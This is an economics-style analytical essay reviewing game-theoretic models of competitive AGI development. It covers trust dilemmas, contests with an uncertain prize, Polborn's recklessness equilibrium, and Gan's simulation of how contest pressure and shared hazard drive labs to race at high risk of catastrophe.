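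Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, the kind of coordination game that Abraham and colleagues describe. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. They therefore think imperfect ways of checking on a rival would be enough.

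Another of their examples gives a much higher figure. The United States thinks its own project has a 10 percent chance of ending in loss of control, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. If the government regards both outcomes as equally bad, it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would too. The figure is higher because this example leaves out the danger of war and the threat to American democracy. Much of the case for a trust dilemma rests on those two dangers, and a government confident that it could manage them would have less reason to hold back.

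### What the winner would gain

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that advocates of racing also overestimate the private benefit of winning. AGI may give its owner power over countries that have nothing like it, but not over a rival one generation behind. If capability came in numbered levels, a country might need to be at level 30 to have power over a rival at level 15.

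They give several reasons why a lead of that size would be hard to get. Catching up may be easier than pushing the frontier forward, especially if extra computing power brings diminishing returns. A rival could also steal the technology, since AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 can withstand the most determined attacks by a well-resourced state. A desperate rival could sabotage or bomb a data center. AI that rapidly improved itself might open up a large lead, but it would also raise the chance that no country controlled the result.

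Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count competition as an AGI race unless the winner would gain a decisive advantage. They write that a race needs a defined goal, and that there is no such thing as a GDP race. Losing a competition without a decisive advantage would also be much less frightening, because the loser could catch up. On this account, doubt about whether AI has a finish line is a reason to hold back.

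They call these considerations inconclusive and begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 to reflect the dangers of racing, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 to reflect doubts about a decisive advantage. A country now does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races, so any doubt about the rival favors racing. The game becomes a trust dilemma only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of working together. Their case for restraint therefore depends on whether countries would use an agreement to work together, as well as on a smaller prize.

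The table shows how confident a racer must be in a rival's restraint under each set of payoffs. The last row uses the earlier example for Abraham and colleagues, with a shared loss of 15.

| Payoffs | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
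| Abraham and colleagues | 70 | 67 | 55 | 43 | 80% |

Nobody measured these payoffs, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of theirs matters. But all three games are trust dilemmas, and they require very different amounts of trust, so showing that the AI race is a trust dilemma does not show that restraint is achievable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country's own racing makes its rivals more likely to race. They wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing relatively little and many leading models were open for anyone to use. A year later, Tan assumed the race was already under way. This disagreement explains much of the difference between their conclusions, because restraint may influence rivals that have not yet committed to racing but cannot influence those that are certain to race.

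### Racers who doubt the disaster

All these arguments depend on how dangerous racers believe the race is, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model the firms agree on this exactly. Suppose that in their example one firm puts the effective hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.3. The sceptical firm thinks racing beats pacing whatever its rival does, so it races. The worried firm faces a rival that always races, and 0.9 is below the cutoff of 1.0 for slowing down alone, so it races too, even though it considers the race disastrous.

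If the worried firm put the hazard at 1.2, it would slow down while it was ahead. This would keep both firms safe only until the sceptic caught up and crossed the danger line. The firms also have to agree on where the line is, because a firm that places it further ahead may believe it is pacing while its rival thinks it is racing.

How likely a disaster must seem to restrain a racer depends on how bad the racer thinks it would be. Suppose a racer with no competition would gain V by building the technology safely, lose L in a disaster, and neither gain nor lose if nobody builds it. The racer should hold back if the chance of disaster is above V/(V + L). If L is nine times V, that threshold is 10 percent. But a company that counts only its own profits, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do, can lose no more than its business. It will tolerate far more danger than a government that fears for its population,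 or an executive who expects to die in the disaster.

Some people keep racing even though they believe the danger is serious. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what makes coordination so difficult when four of the people apparently giving in to the pressure to race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. Part of the answer may be the number of competitors and the resources they have. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Their model also offers some support for restraint. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too.

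Mistrust can have the same effect as disbelief. In one version of the model in *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms would prefer to stop at once if the other did, but suspects that its rival may never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster strikes, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A lab that publicly describes its competitors as reckless may therefore undermine both the trust it needs from them and its own willingness to stop.

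### Where the pace of safety comes from

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot speed up safety research or neglect it, because its speed, g, is constant. They therefore have no control over one of the main things that determines whether they will restrain themselves, since both cutoffs depend on g. For example, if the hazard is always 0.9 beyond the danger line, and α and β are 2 and 1 as before, the firms cannot sustain pacing when g is below 0.1, and racing is not an equilibrium when g is above 0.55. Between these speeds, either pacing or racing can happen.

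Real laboratories do a good deal of safety research. If their results help everyone, each has a reason to leave the work to its rivals, which would slow the research even when nobody is racing. A race could slow it further by drawing people and computing power into capability work. That further slowdown would make racing more dangerous than it is in the model, and so give the laboratories a stronger reason to avoid it.

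Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe and answer a different objection from advocates of racing. Safety researchers may need the most capable systems, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing capability would slow safety too. In the extreme case, safety always advances at half the speed of capability, so no steady pace would keep the two level, and the firms could avoid danger only by stopping altogether.

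Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that doubling the speed of a race halves the time researchers have with each generation of systems before the next arrives. They add that some of the necessary work is political, such as reaching an agreement that would keep the loser of a race from starting a war, and that better models cannot speed up this political work much. If they are right, at least part of safety progress depends on time alone.

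The case for pacing would weaken even if safety depended only partly on capability. Suppose safety advances at a speed of 0.25 plus half the speed of the leading firm. The firms can still pace at half speed, as in the original example, so they give up the same growth. But if they race, safety now advances at 0.75 instead of 0.5, and they move away from the danger line half as fast. The effective hazard drops from 0.9 to about 0.54, and pacing is worth 0.400 against 0.394 for racing. Both firms would still prefer to pace, but by so little that a small disagreement about the danger could lead either to race.

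## When racers are unsure or disagree about what the prize is worth

Racers can misjudge or disagree about the value of the prize as easily as the danger. Shared uncertainty about the prize usually changes little, because each racer acts as if it were worth the average of its possible values. Disagreement can do much more harm, because the racer with the highest estimate of its value may determine how much risk everyone faces.

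### Doubt that every racer shares

In the plain Tullock contest, two racers each spend a quarter of the prize. Aiche, Einy and colleagues (2017) prove in *Information in Tullock Contests* that if neither racer knows what the prize is worth and both have the same information, each spends a quarter of its average value. Each racer therefore spends 25 whether the prize is sure to be worth 100 or has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 1,000, even though in the second case it will probably turn out to be worth nothing.

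If both racers learn whether the prize is real before they spend anything, they spend nothing nine times in ten and 250 each the tenth time, so the average is still 25 each. The information only concentrates their effort in the case where the prize is huge.

These results assume that racers care only about their average gain. In *Risky Rents*, Guigou, Lovat and Treich (2016) found that risk-averse contestants who compete for shares of a prize, as companies compete for shares of a market, always spend less on a risky prize than on a certain one with the same average value. A larger share of a risky prize exposes them to more risk, so they value it less than the same share of a certain prize.

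The size of this effect depends on the racers' other wealth. Suppose two companies compete for a market that will be worth 50 or 150 with equal odds, and each values every doubling of its final wealth equally. If they have no other wealth, each spends about 16 instead of 25. If each also has 100 in the bank, it spends 22.5. A rich company with many other businesses, or one whose shareholders own many other stocks, should behave almost as if it cared only about averages. Making a risky prize riskier need not reduce spending further, because a company with a worse worst case also needs extra income more. Guigou and his coauthors could prove a further fall only for contestants who are not too risk-averse.

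A chance to quit later has the opposite effect. Suppose two racers will learn the value of the prize partway through, and must then pay 10 to stay in, on top of whatever they spend on competing. If the prize is certain to be 100, staying in is worth 15 to each. If the prize has a one-in-ten chance of being 1,000 and is otherwise worthless, they quit when it is worthless and gain 240 each when it is 1,000, an average of 24. Racers will therefore pay more to enter the uncertain race. A company that has committed to years of payments for data centers benefits less from the chance to quit, because quitting would be expensive.

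If racers can learn what the prize is worth only by taking part, the option to quit makes entering more attractive. If they can learn it by waiting, they have a reason to stay out for now. Tan notes that in Weeds's model, enough uncertainty can make both firms delay, like marathon runners who stay together and put off the sprint.

### How the cost of speed changes the result

In Tullock's model, every unit of effort costs the same. Aiche and colleagues also considered races in which each extra unit costs more than the last. Their result depends on effort multiplied by the cost of one more unit. Racers who share better information about the prize make less effort on average if this product grows at an increasing rate as effort rises, and more if it grows at a decreasing rate.

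Suppose a lab must spend four times as much to double its speed, which fits Parrack's estimate that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. Two labs compete for a prize that has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 1,000 and is otherwise worth nothing. If they don't know whether the prize is real, each chooses a speed of 3.5. If they find out first, each chooses a speed of 11.2 when the prize is real and zero when it isn't, for an average of only 1.1. Each lab spends 12.5 on average either way. The informed labs get less speed for their money because they spend it all in the one case where the prize is real, and each extra unit of speed costs more than the last.

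A lower average speed is not necessarily safer. If disaster strikes above a speed of 8, the uninformed labs never go that fast, but the informed ones do whenever the prize is real.

Racers may be unsure about the cost of progress instead of the value of the prize. Einy and colleagues show that better information then increases average effort in the plain contest. If the prize is 100 and each unit of effort will cost either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal odds, two racers who don't know the cost each exert 25 units. If they know it, they each exert 50 units when the cost is 0.5 and 16.7 when it is 1.5, an average of 33.3.

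### When one racer knows more than the other

Wärneryd (2000) studied a contest between two parties in which only one knows what the prize is worth. They spend less in total than they would if both knew or if neither did, and the uninformed party is more likely to win.

Suppose the prize is equally likely to be worth 50 or 150, and only one racer knows which. Under Aiche and colleagues' formula, the uninformed racer spends 23.3. The informed racer spends 10.8 when the prize is small and 35.8 when it is large, which also averages 23.3. The uninformed racer wins 54 percent of the time, but most of those wins come when the prize is small. After costs, it gains 23.3 on average, compared with 30 for the informed racer.

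Spending falls much more when the prize is unlikely to be worth anything. If the prize has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 1,000 and is otherwise worthless, each racer spends only 8.3 on average, a third of what it would spend if both were equally informed. The uninformed racer spends cautiously because it will beat an informed rival easily only when the prize is worthless. The informed racer spends nothing on a worthless prize and 82.6 on a real one. It would spend 250 if its rival also knew the prize was real, so a lab that keeps such knowledge to itself has less reason to hurry.

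Some of these results hold only when there are two racers. In one example from Aiche and colleagues, two racers know the value of the prize and a third does not, and the informed racers spend more on average (1.62 each) than the uninformed one (1.39). In another, one informed racer faces seven uninformed ones and wins slightly more often than any one of them.

*Ambiguous political power and contest efforts* examines a different kind of private information, about who will decide the contest. Each contestant has a hint that may be wrong. Total effort is the same whether the hints are perfect or useless, but it is lower in between, unless everyone always gets the same hint. It falls furthest, by about a fifth, when the hints are independent and each is right about 85 percent of the time. Contestants with different hints presumably court different people, and so compete less directly. AI labs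 with different hunches about which achievement will count may likewise compete less directly.

### When the keenest racer sets the pace

In these contests, racers would agree about the prize if they had the same information. But governments and labs often disagree even when they have read the same reports. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) shows what can happen when racers value winning differently and share a danger.

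Each of n racers chooses a level of recklessness, x, by deciding how many restrictions to put on its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology more powerful. Disaster strikes everyone if any racer crosses a danger line whose location nobody knows, so the chance of disaster depends only on the most reckless racer. If there is no disaster, the racers compete in a Tullock contest with decisiveness m, in which x takes the place of spending.

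A disaster is worth −1 to each racer, surviving a rival's win is worth 0, and winning is worth π, which can differ between racers. A racer with a π of 1 would be indifferent between letting its rival win safely and taking an even chance of victory or disaster. Enmity in these terms is π/(1 + π), so a π of 1 means an enmity of 0.5. Polborn illustrates a π of zero with the physicist Arthur Compton, who recalled thinking that Nazi rule would be better than any chance of an atomic bomb ending human life.

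When one racer is more cautious than another, its caution doesn't reduce the chance of disaster, because the more reckless racer already determines that chance. The cautious racer can drop restrictions until it is equally reckless, which improves its chance of winning without adding any danger. Every racer in this position will do the same, however little it values winning, so in equilibrium all of them are equally reckless.

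Once they are level, any racer that goes further raises the danger for everyone, itself included. The one most tempted to do so is the one with the highest π. If it is content to stay put, so are all the others. If it isn't, it moves ahead and the others follow. A level of recklessness can therefore be an equilibrium only if

(n − 1)/n² × mπ/(1 + π/n) ≤ survival elasticity

where π is the highest valuation among the racers. (The condition does not apply when all of them have already dropped every restriction, because nobody can go further.) The survival elasticity is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding disaster falls when recklessness rises by 1 percent. In Polborn's example, a 1 percent rise cuts that chance from 60 to 58.8 percent. This is a fall of 2 percent, so the elasticity is 2.

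The left side compares the keenest racer's possible gains and losses. If it becomes 1 percent more reckless than the others, its chance of winning rises by m(n − 1)/n² percentage points, or a quarter of a point with two racers and an m of 1. It values winning at π. If disaster strikes, it loses its survival, worth 1, and its share of the hoped-for prize, worth π/n.

With two racers and an m of 1, the left side is 0.17 if the highest π is 1 and 0.42 if it is 10. It never exceeds 0.5, however high π is, because a bigger prize also gives a racer more to lose in a disaster.

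Polborn converts these figures into a chance of disaster, assuming that danger rises in proportion to recklessness. If the left side is L, the chance of disaster in the safest equilibrium is L/(1 + L). The table gives the results for two racers.

| Highest π | Enmity of that racer | Left side at m = 1 | Chance of disaster at m = 1 | At m = 4 | At m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 2% | 9% | 19% |
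| 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 14% | 40% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 29% | 63% | 81% |
| No limit | 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 83% |

The top row describes racers who mind disaster ten times as much as they want to win. Even these racers accept a 19 percent chance of disaster in a decisive race. Polborn proves that, for any positive valuations, every racer drops all its restrictions if the contest is decisive enough.

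These are also the best outcomes available. Everyone being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium, because nobody can reduce the danger alone. Polborn notes that racers could reach the safest equilibrium if they moved in turn and each saw what the others had done before them.

### Disagreement about an unclear prize

Polborn's racers want different things, and he does not discuss racers who want the same thing but disagree about how much of it winning would bring. But in both cases each racer acts on its own estimate of what the prize is worth, so it is reasonable to infer from his model that disagreement about an unclear prize harms safety, even if the average estimate is modest.

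Two racers with an m of 1 who both put π at 1 run a 14 percent risk of disaster. If one puts it at 0.1 and the other at 1.9, the average is the same but the risk is 20 percent. Disagreement can raise the risk much more in a larger group. Suppose nine racers put π at 0.1 and a tenth puts it at 10. The risk is 31 percent, compared with 8 percent if all ten held the average belief, about 1.1, and below 1 percent if the tenth racer agreed with the rest.

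Americans disagree widely about how much a Chinese lead would matter. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled away implies a very high π. Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser implies a much lower one. In Polborn's model, a government that agreed with Fearon would still end up as reckless as a rival that agreed with Bessent.

The racer that sets the pace is also likely to have overestimated the prize. If all the racers are estimating the same prize and their errors are random, the highest estimate is probably too high. This would matter less if racers learned from each other, since the most optimistic one might reconsider its estimate on seeing that the others were lower. But it might instead conclude that the others had missed something.

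People who overrate their own chances add to the problem. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) models players who overestimate how much their effort affects the outcome. More overconfidence can raise or lower existing competitors' effort, depending on how strong it is relative to the number of players, but it always draws more players into the contest. A field that people choose to enter may therefore contain a disproportionate share of overconfident people.

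In an ordinary contest, by contrast, disagreement about the prize's value tends to reduce total spending. *Contests with Ambiguity* (Kelsey and Melkonyan, 2018) sets out the standard result for two racers with unequal valuations. If both value the prize at 100, they spend 50 in total. If one values it at 150 and the other at 50, they spend 28.1 and 9.4, or 37.5 in total. At 180 and 20, they spend only 16.2 and 1.8. The racer that values the prize less competes much less, so its rival can spend less too.

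That cannot happen in Polborn's main model because racers there can be reckless without spending anything. A racer that expects little from winning still has no reason to keep a precaution that protects nobody. Polborn acknowledges that if going faster costs money, racers that value winning much less than the others may stay behind. Disagreement is therefore likely to do more harm to precautions that a lab can drop without spending money, such as a testing period or a limit on what its AI may do, than to decisions about buying more computing power.

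The inference also depends on Polborn's assumption that the most reckless racer alone determines the danger. This assumption suits a danger that any lab could release on its own, even one that is behind. In Armstrong's model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a cautious team racing a reckless one still has a reason to be careful, because its precautions will matter if it wins.

### When nobody can put odds on the outcome

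Racers who disagree about what the prize is worth may each be confident in their own estimate, or they may have no estimate they trust, which is ambiguity in the technical sense. Kelsey and Melkonyan argue that ambiguity is likely when events are rare, the outcome depends on other people, or technology is new, and that patent races can have all three features. Their model concerns ambiguity about rivals' effort, not about the prize.

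Each racer in the model has a best guess about its rivals' spending but doesn't fully trust it. It also gives some weight to the worst case, in which rivals spend as much as they can, and to the best case, in which they spend as little as they can. Pessimists give more weight to the worst case and optimists to the best.

The table applies the model to a prize of 100, where each rival might spend anything from 5 to 100. Racers put half their weight on their best guess. Pessimists put nine tenths of the other half on the worst case, and optimists put nine tenths of it on the best case.

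| Number of racers | Spending by each without ambiguity | Pessimists | Optimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 19.4 | 20.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 10.2 | 19.5 |

Two racers who value the prize equally always put in less effort under ambiguity, whatever their attitude to it. Extra effort helps most in a close race. A pessimist fears that its rival is too far ahead to catch, and an optimist hopes that its rival is hardly trying, so both see less point in extra effort. If only one racer becomes less sure about its rival, both slow down, but the rival slows down less and gains an advantage.

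With five racers, each competes against the combined effort of four others and normally expects to lose. An optimistic racer that imagines the others are barely trying thinks it has a real chance, so it works harder. In Kelsey and Melkonyan's own example, which uses the same prize and limits, strongly optimistic racers overspend when there are between 4 and 16 of them. Secrecy about progress might therefore slow a race between two governments but speed up a race among several optimistic labs.

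These results come from contests in which luck plays a large part. *Ambiguity aversion in the all‐pay auction and war of attrition* considers a contest in which everyone pays and the highest bidder always wins. Players who dislike ambiguity bid less than usual if they value the prize little and more than usual if they value it highly. If the most eager racer determines the danger for everyone, as in Polborn's model, ambiguity would make a race in which luck matters little more dangerous. In a war of attrition, where players compete to hold out longest, ambiguity aversion may lower every player's bid.

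When the prize is ambiguous, the effect of pessimism depends on which part of it is unknown. Suppose two racers always plan for the worst case. If only the winner's reward is unknown, they plan for its lowest value and spend less. But if winning is worth exactly 100 and losing is worth somewhere between 0 and 80, the worst case is that the loser gets nothing. They compete for the full 100 and spend 25 each, while two optimists who expected the loser to get 80 would spend 5 each. Uncertainty about the rewards of AI should therefore make pessimists slow down, unless the uncertainty is about what would happen to the loser, which should make them speed up.

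Racers may be unsure what both winning and losing are worth. Suppose AI will either let its owner dominate, which is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, or benefit both equally, at 50 each. For a racer that is ahead, the worst case is shared benefits, which extra spending would not improve. For a racer that is behind, the worst case is domination, so it wants to catch up. Each will therefore match its rival but has no reason to pass it. Under Tullock's formula, two such racers can settle at any equal level of spending up to 25. If they knew that the two possibilities were equally likely, they would spend exactly 12.5 each. This kind of ambiguity makes restraint possible but does not ensure it, because they would also keep up with a fast rival.

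Two racers can also agree on the evidence but act as if they disagreed, because one is more optimistic about the prize. That racer's optimism can be enough to cause a rush. Suppose the evidence allows any π from 0.1 to 10, and m is 1. In Polborn's model, the risk of disaster is 2 percent if both racers assume the lowest value and 29 percent if either assumes the highest.

People may respond to ambiguity less than these models suggest. In *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, Cabrales, Braas and colleagues had 1,500 people in Spain play a game in which a group succeeds only if its members contribute enough in total. In theory, players who plan for the worst should contribute more when the odds are unknown than when they are known. On average, ambiguity made no difference to contributions. The game is more like paying for shared safety than like a race, so it is better evidence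 about how people treat an unclear danger than an unclear prize.

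## How much of the haste the prize explains

Uncertainty about the prize's value can change a racer's speed only if the racer is hurrying because of the prize. AI labs have other reasons to hurry, since money is worth more the sooner it comes and much of the danger added by speeding up falls on rivals. If these reasons explain most of the rush, uncertainty about the prize matters little. In November 2026, Gan tried to measure how much of the rush comes from the contest for a prize.

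### Three labs and a dangerous period

In Gan's model, three labs race through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes the scenario from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. A lab at full speed puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

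Each lab chooses a single research share for the whole period. Its safety share stays at 5 percent, so the lab can be more careful only by going slower. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, and a year of that research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64 percent. But a lab has to cut its research share drastically to gain much time, because its computing power doubles every six months and research speed grows only with the square root of the computing power used. Halving the research share delays the end of the period from 18 months to 22.

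One lab wins the prize, and each lab's chance of winning depends on when it finishes compared with the others. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^m, where m, the decisiveness, is 0.075. A year's head start multiplies the odds by 2.5, so a lab exactly a year ahead of both rivals wins 55 percent of the time. Whoever wins, each lab also keeps a business worth a third of the prize, which puts enmity at 0.75. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs.

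### Why each lab goes faster than the group would like

Suppose the labs are tied, and each has a business worth 1 and a one in three chance of a prize worth 3. Each lab's expected payoff is then 2 if there is no catastrophe. Finishing a month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.05, or 2.5 percent of its expected payoff. The lab also receives the whole payoff a month sooner, which is worth another 0.25 percent at Gan's interest rate, for a total gain of 2.75 percent.

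In return, the lab accepts more danger. A month's delay at one lab lowers the total danger only a third as much as a month's delay at all three. A lab will therefore slow down by itself only if a month's delay at all three would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at least three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent (from 25 percent to about 27, for example). Gan calls this figure the lab's hurdle. In general,

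hurdle for a racing lab = n × (r + gain from better odds)

hurdle for a common rule = r

where n is the number of labs and r is the interest rate. A common rule sets one research share for every lab so as to maximize their joint profits. Its hurdle is only 0.25 percent, because one of the labs will get the prize however slowly they all go, and the rule counts all of the danger.

Gan can then switch off either force. If the prize goes to a lab at random, labs have no contest to win but still ignore the risk they impose on each other. If each lab counts in full the danger that its own research adds, the contest remains but the hazard externality disappears. The table gives the results for the 75 percent scenario and, in the last column, for one in which full speed has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. (The length in the second row comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the middle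 two figures in the last column from the percentages Gan reports.)

| What drives the labs | Hurdle per month | Research share | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe | Chance in the low-risk case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 25% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% | 8% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% | 10% |
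| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 4% |

Racing labs finish the period in 18 months, while under a common rule it would last 69. The second figure is so high partly because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. Over 69 months it would grow about 2,900-fold, so a tiny share of it would eventually be enough to finish the research. It is doubtful that anyone would keep building data centers at that rate for nearly six years with hardly any research to run on them. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the best version would have a research share of 7.7 percent, a period of 30 months and a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

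### Dividing the blame between two forces

How much of the haste the prize explains depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and would be 6 percent under a common rule. Removing the contest first lowers it to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of that gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent. In the low-risk case, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if done first and 20 percent if done second, for an average of 44 percent.

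The order in which the two forces are removed matters because one multiplies the other. Starting from the common rule's hurdle of 0.25 percent, the hazard externality alone adds 0.5 points and the contest alone adds 2.5, but together they add 8. The other 5 points appear only when a lab that wants to win can also leave two thirds of the danger to its rivals. Removing either force eliminates those 5 points, so whichever one Gan removes first gets the credit for them. Averaging the two orders is a reasonable convention for splitting the credit, but no calculation can show that the 5 points belong to one force or the other.

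The order may not matter much for policy. In the high-risk case, making the prize less attractive would alone prevent more than half of the avoidable danger, and so would making labs bear more of the risk. A government that could not do one could still do the other.

### How much of the answer is built in

Nobody has observed how strongly a head start raises an AI lab's chance of lasting commercial leadership. Gan instead assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then set m to the value that makes this their best choice. At that speed, a month's delay by all the labs would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 8.3 percent. The interest rate and the hazard externality can explain why labs refuse a delay that would raise that chance by up to 0.75 percent. Gan attributes the rest to the contest.

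The effect attributed to the contest is therefore a residual, so it includes anything else that makes labs hurry. Executives may be overconfident about safety, for instance, or investors may be impatient. Gan acknowledges this and says that the contest's 94 percent share of the extra hurdle follows largely from the assumed speed.

In the low-risk case, labs race at the same speed, but a month's delay is worth only 1.7 percent, so a much weaker contest is enough to explain their haste. By Gan's formula, m falls from 0.075 to about 0.01. A year's head start then multiplies a lab's odds by 1.12 instead of 2.5, and a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 36 percent of the time, barely more than the one in three it would win with no lead. The same haste is therefore consistent with a year's lead mattering a great deal or barely at all, depending on how dangerous the race is.

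If full speed has less than about a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, labs would reach the assumed speed without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, which is presumably more dangerous than the average future, so they do not settle whether the risk at full speed is below 12 percent. But a lab acts on the danger it believes in. A lab that put the danger at 10 percent would race this fast with no prize to win, even if the true figure were 75 percent, and Gan's method would then wrongly attribute its haste to the contest.

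The fit also cannot separate the size of the prize from decisiveness, because only their combined effect on the hurdle matters. With m held at 0.075, reducing the prize from three times the value of a lab's business to one times that value lowers labs' research share from 50 to about 8 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. Halving m with the prize unchanged has the same effect. Doubling m raises the research share to 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe to 81 percent. So if the high-risk case is roughly right, labs' beliefs about what winning is worth greatly affect the chance of catastrophe.

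As in the Tullock contest, though, uncertainty about the prize slows these labs only if it lowers the prize's expected value. While the labs are level, uncertainty about how much a month's head start matters also slows them only if it lowers the expected benefit of that head start.

The fixed safety share is another strong assumption, which Gan tests by imposing a higher share on every lab. When 25 percent of computing power goes to safety, racing labs raise their research share to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule. Because labs use part of the added safety to go faster, Gan expects little slowing from the safety audits in an accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026.

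### Slowing down alone and publishing everything

If one lab alone adopts the common rule's research share, it achieves 27 percent of what the rule would. Its two rivals cut their own shares from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. The rivals might not have slowed down, because when one lab drops back, the others become more likely to win. Each then has more to lose in a catastrophe, but also gains more from a further head start. After a small cut by one of three labs, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's business and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times a lab's business.

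Immediate publication of capability findings would remove both forces. All three labs would work from one shared frontier, so no lab could improve its odds of winning by doing extra research. Sharing would also remove the hazard externality. A lab with a private frontier keeps all the time its research saves but bears only a third of the danger. With a shared frontier, each lab contributes a third of the total research, so its work brings its own finish forward by only a third as much. Its benefit and its danger are then reduced in the same proportion, and it weighs them as a common rule would. Labs would therefore choose the common rule's average research share of 0.06 percent without enforcement.

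In Gan's model, openness makes rushing pointless because everybody can catch up, contrary to the common worry that catching up speeds up a race. But the result depends on labs publishing everything immediately. If they publish after a delay, each gets a head start for that long, and any research they keep private restores some of the reward for speed. The model also leaves out the fact that rivals abroad can read the findings. Because Gan interprets catastrophe as AI escaping control, the model omits the danger that published findings would help someone build a weapon. The argument that openness slows racing is sound within these limits, but it would be risky to act on without a way to address misuse.

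### More firms and a fixed pool of resources

In Gan's model, labs cannot move resources between speed and safety. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues centers on how firms divide scarce resources between the two. Spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending more on safety lowers the chance that the firm's AGI causes a catastrophe, but delays the AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

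Dziuda, one of the economists, explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, why firms race even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value, once there are more than a critical number of them. Other firms are racing, and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

Tan's racers deploy at an expected loss for much the same reason. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add an account of how firms get into this position, in which the danger grows with the number of firms until AGI is no longer worth having.

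Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, more resources can make AGI safer because firms spend part of the increase on safety, so limits on computing power could make it less safe. Dziuda favors limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both speed and safety. She and her coauthors also find that a government project that put safety first could encourage private firms to be more careful.

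Gan finds that more labs make the race faster even if each new lab brings its own computing power. With the prize still worth three times a lab's business, two labs take 28 months and have a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. With three labs, the race takes 18 months and the chance rises to 75 percent. Four labs race at the maximum speed, and the chance is 81 percent. These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed is the same regardless of the number of labs, so each lab's share of it shrinks as the field grows. Adding teams also makes each team less careful in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

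### When a third racer makes things safer

Polborn, one of the three economists who wrote the 2026 paper, had published a model the year before that gives the opposite result. In that model, a race between two competitors is the most dangerous, and adding a third or fourth makes racers more careful. The conflict largely disappears when his condition is worked out for different numbers of racers.

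The left side of that condition measures the keenest racer's temptation to be slightly more reckless than the others. Putting n = 2 and n = 3 into it gives

two racers: mπ / (4 + 2π)

three racers: 2mπ / (9 + 3π)

where π is what winning is worth to the keenest racer, on a scale where the loss from disaster is 1. The two are equal when 9 + 3π = 8 + 4π, which means π = 1. If the prize is worth less than the loss from disaster, two racers are more reckless than three. If it is worth more, three are more reckless than two. Polborn states the limit at π = 1 in his proposition, though his abstract and conclusion present the benefit of extra racers without it.

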